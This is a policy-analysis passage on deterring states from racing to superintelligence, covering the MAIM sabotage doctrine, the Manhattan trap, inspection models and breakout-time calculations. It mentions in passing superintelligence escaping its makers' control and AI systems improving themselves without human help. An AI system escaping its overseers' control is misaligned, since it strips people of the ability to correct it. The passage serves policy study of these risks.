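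Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure, and suggest that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect a disarming strike to work. Deterrence depends more on what leaders believe than on who is right. A leader who expects permanent dominance would accept a very high risk of getting caught, and foreign analysts might not know that the leader expects it.

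### Catching a project in time

As with arms control treaties, detection deters a covert project only if rivals have time to decide on a response and carry it out before the project's breakout time runs out. The *p* in the cheating inequality should therefore be the chance of detecting the project in time to stop it. In the earlier example with three independent sources, other states had a 55 percent chance of detecting a project each year, and so an 80 percent chance over two years. If they need six months to decide and respond, they have to detect it in the first 18 months, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.45¹·⁵, or about 70 percent. With a gain four times the loss, the project is now worth attempting, even though the annual chance of detection hasn't changed.

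Governments could take longer to decide on a response than to carry it out. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years even though satellite pictures showed the radar clearly, and evidence about a training run would be much harder to interpret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

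Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a plan for deterring bids for AI dominance without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence on its own would sabotage the project before it is finished. The attacks would escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centers and, if those failed, wider hostilities. Each state would hold back because it would expect its own project to be sabotaged.

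MAIM relies on attacking first, whereas mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls, relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The saboteur doesn't have to admit responsibility, because the risk of sabotage may deter a project no matter who the saboteur is.

The proposal assumes that large AI projects are easy to see and easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) cites data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily, lax security at most laboratories, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The evidence in earlier sections supports this assumption for the largest commercial sites, but it is weaker for sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government has designed to be secret.

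MAIM most needs to deter what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. It is hard to know when a rival has started one. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that a recursion is too similar to permitted activities, such as letting AI write software unaided. A company could gradually hand over research to its models and never take a step large enough to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, so foreign spies would struggle even more.

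Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact red line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and although nobody has defined "devastating", no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a good answer to the complaint that the red line is vague, but it doesn't address the complaint that rivals can't monitor it. Everybody would notice a blackout, whereas a laboratory can turn its research over to AI without any outward change. Rendall and colleagues think this handover has arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

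Abecassis also points out that the plan is circular. Its proponents say that threatening sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but if states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, the threat is empty until they have them. States could avoid this problem by punishing something visible, such as a refusal to admit inspectors to a large known data center. MIRI prefers an even earlier red line, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that governments might need earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be too fast, so the two sides disagree less than it appears from their essays.

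### Acting on a mistaken warning

Jason Ross Arnold worries more about errors. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. The opposite mistake is to count chips and data centers carefully but miss a new kind of model that needs fewer of them. Each government would also know that the other might attack on weak evidence, which gives both a reason to attack first.

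A version of the cheating inequality shows how bad this could be. Suppose that stopping a real project spares the attacker a harm of *H*, that attacking an innocent site harms the attacker by *M*, and that the warning is correct with probability *q*. The attacker gains on average from attacking when *q* > *M* ÷ (*H* + *M*). If *H* is four times *M*, the attacker should act on any warning that is more than 20 percent likely to be right. In the example from the section on probability models, a single warning sign was right about 30 percent of the time, so a government following this rule would attack, and about seven in ten such attacks would hit an innocent site. Greater fear of losing the race raises *H*, so a more fearful government will act on weaker evidence.

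Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about this, since frightened governments could attack each other without a doctrine for it. They also argue that MAIM would reduce mistakes by encouraging talks, inspections and a slow escalation from minor sabotage to serious attacks. Starting with minor sabotage would reduce the damage from an error. But a doctrine that requires officials to prepare attacks in advance could also make them quicker to launch those attacks, and nobody has evidence about which effect would be larger. A narrower version of Arnold's objection still holds. MAIM needs better information than states now seem to have, and spying to get it could look like an attempt to steal the technology.

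### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage might slow a project without stopping it. MIRI notes that even the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In two series of war games about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides still made progress, but more slowly. War games are weak evidence, but the result is plausible for a company with many data centers.

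Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage would make racing less worthwhile, steer rivals away from the riskiest methods, and provide several years to set up verification, but they don't claim it would stop a determined rival permanently. MAIM therefore looks better as a way to gain time than as a lasting balance like nuclear deterrence.

A state might also be afraid to carry out the threat. Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI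 were visibly improving itself very quickly, but by then there might be little time left.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates that if the United States leads, there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgments, but they illustrate how an argument with several plausible steps can still be unlikely to hold.

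The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to make their projects harder to find. Delaney observes that supporters of MAIM should want data centers to be in remote places, with computer security short of the strictest, so that rivals can watch and damage them with few casualties. A government that preferred to race would strengthen its buildings and spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such measures would take time and money and reveal hostile intentions, though they would reveal intentions only if outsiders could see them.

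### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a crash program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for such a program also make it self-defeating. The program's supporters assume that the first state with superintelligence could overpower all others, and that governments understand this. If they are right, China and Russia would see an American program as a threat to their survival and would have good reason to attack it before it succeeded.

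Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack. Rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. Rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the American lead would be too small to leave time for safety work. Or the United States might keep the program secret, though the two think this unlikely because of the power, buildings, chips and researchers it would need. Keeping foreign spies out would also give their governments more reason to attack, since they could no longer keep pace by stealing the research.

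The best counterargument is that a state could hide its cluster, for example by putting the chips inside a working factory. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or better algorithms could make a project harder to distinguish from civilian AI. That would weaken the trap most for a state that had stolen a nearly finished model. It would weaken the trap least for a state trying to overtake the whole industry, because that state would probably still need a cluster large enough to attract attention.

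The trap also depends on rivals being able to tell whether a large project they have detected is a bid for superintelligence or a commercial data center. If they can't, they might ignore a real bid or attack a company that was only serving customers.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but would rather race than be left behind. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *c* can expect 10*c* from restraint and 2*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + *c*, from racing. Restraint is better whenever *c* is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

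That low threshold depends on a lone racer getting only 2. Katzke and Futerman chose a low figure because they think superintelligence might escape its makers' control, provoke a war or destroy democracy at home. If the lone racer got 9, restraint would require 50 percent confidence, and at 10 or more no amount of trust would be enough. The same paper includes a less reassuring example, in which an American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If both outcomes would be equally disastrous, the government will go ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China was not building one.

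Verification therefore has to deter states that hope to gain by cheating and reassure states that would comply if they trusted the other side. Katzke and Futerman are right that even imperfect verification can provide this reassurance when leaders see racing as very dangerous. But leaders who are confident that they can control what they build may race even if verification is good.

### Why openness can prevent a deal

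If better detection makes cheating less attractive, governments that want an agreement should presumably welcome inspectors. They often don't. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a mathematical model in which one state could arm and another watches it. A simplified version ignores the discount on future benefits. In each period, a state that cheats has a chance *λ* of finishing its weapon. If it doesn't finish, the other side has a chance *τ* of detecting the attempt. A deal can last if

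(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *W* − *k*,

where *S* is what the deal saves the two sides compared with an arms race or war, *W* is the gain from finishing the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, multiplied by the most the cheater could lose as a result. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose *S* is 10, *W* is 50 and *k* is 1 (invented figures). If a cheater has a 5 percent chance of finishing in each period, the other side needs an 11 percent chance of detecting an unfinished attempt. If the cheater works faster, the required chance of detection rises to 33 percent when the chance of finishing is 10 percent, and to 88 percent when it is 20 percent.

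When satellites and spies can detect violations reliably enough, states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the inspected state cooperates. But inspectors may learn where a country is weak, which would make it easier to attack or outarm. Suppose a state could safely accept inspections that raised the chance of detecting a violation to at most 60 percent. A deal that required a 33 percent chance would be possible, but one that required 88 percent would fail, even though both sides would be better off with that deal than with none.

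The model implies that the two sides could always make a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, even when a cheater could quickly gain a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is a strong argument for the secret-preserving inspection equipment described in the previous section.

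Past negotiations fit the model fairly well. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of armaments to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which foreign spies could count without help. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors partly because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries.

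Their model leaves out false alarms, which matter for AI. It assumes that monitors may miss cheating but never report cheating that didn't happen, and that both sides know how large the gain from cheating is. Allowing for false alarms and disagreement about the gain would probably make deals harder to reach.

### How the tradeoff applies to data centers

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. In Katzke and Futerman's summary of the theory, agreements are easiest when outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not widely used across the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects might meet both, because they would need the very largest data centers and nobody would yet depend on their results. States could keep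 these training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI to reduce the risk of exposing secrets.

Daley is more doubtful, because one cluster may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Governments could separate these uses at new sites, but doing so at existing ones would be expensive. Katzke and Futerman's argument is most convincing for limits on very large data centers, which could work as a closed deal, while a limit on training runs would need an open one.

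Daley fears that inspection records would expose secrets, and they could expose more over time, because a rival could reanalyze stored data with future AI systems. A rival could also use accurate declarations to choose targets for an attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so the danger is more than theoretical. MAIM depends on rivals being able to find and damage each other's AI projects, but a government that expected such attacks would be reluctant to tell anyone the address and power supply of every site.

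A country that expects to win the AI race might have the strongest reason to refuse an agreement. If neither side expects a lead to last, both gain from Daley's proposed declarations of large training runs, because the declarations prevent surprises. But if the leader thinks a large enough lead would become permanent, declaring its runs would give the other side time to catch up or interfere, so it would reject an agreement that the country behind would welcome. The United States has far more compute than China, so by this reasoning the US government might be harder to persuade, unless it doubted that its lead would last or feared losing control of the technology.

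### Going alone in the open

Detection cannot deter a government that doesn't mind being detected. Most of the world's largest AI projects are public, and no agreement forbids them. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China publicly recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches human abilities.

A government could also leave an agreement openly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can expel the inspectors first and then start arming. The other side would know immediately and could respond, but it could no longer use the inspectors' access to plan an attack. A government would be tempted to do this if it could finish arming quickly, or if it thought its rivals were too slow or too frightened to stop it.

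The cheating inequality still applies, with *p* as the chance that others stop the project. If a secret project has a 90 percent chance of timely detection, and rivals who detect it have a 70 percent chance of stopping it, *p* is 63 percent. Perfect detection would raise *p* only to 70 percent. With a gain four times the loss, a government would still find the project worth trying, and might as well carry it out openly. This leaves out penalties such as sanctions, which could follow detection even if nobody stopped the project. Beyond a certain point, better satellites and more spies add little, and deterrence depends on whether other states are able and willing to respond.

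Early warning is still useful when a country openly leaves a treaty. If the treaty kept chips in sealed or monitored facilities, inspectors would know when the owner locked them out, and other governments could react that day. Rules that made it slow to switch legal chips to forbidden work would give those governments more time to respond.

### Faster progress leaves less time

Faster AI progress shortens the breakout time, but it doesn't necessarily help governments decide faster. The table is based on two invented figures, a 55 percent yearly chance of detection and six months to decide and respond. The last column uses the cheating inequality.

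| Breakout time | Chance of detection in time | Cheating pays if the gain is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 94% | More than 15 times the loss |
| 2 years | 70% | More than 2.3 times the loss |
| 1 year | 33% | More than half the loss |
| 6 months | 0% | Anything above zero |

Halving the breakout time from two years to one cuts the chance of timely detection by more than half, because the six months stay the same. Faster progress may well also increase the expected gain, which would make matters worse.

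The dispute over MAIM therefore depends heavily on how fast AI could improve itself. MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could happen too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider ample time. By the figures in the table, several years would be ample, but six months would not. Delaney points out that very slow progress would also remove much of the danger, since rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive lead. Progress would be hardest to manage if it gave the leader a lasting advantage before other governments could agree on what was happening.

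AI tools might shorten the detection lag as well, but leaders would still have to believe the warning, consult allies and choose a response. Daley therefore wants governments to agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation and what the consequences will be, and wants monitors to report during a training run instead of after it. Preparing such a system could take too long. Scientists spent two decades developing the verification methods for the comprehensive nuclear test ban.

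Agreeing on responses in advance could help considerably. In the example with a one-year breakout, reducing the time to decide and respond from six months to three would raise the chance of timely detection from 33 to 45 percent. But governments would have used some of the three months saved to check whether the warning was right. An immediate inspection prompted by a false alarm would cause little harm, but sabotage or a missile strike could start the war that the agreement was supposed to prevent.
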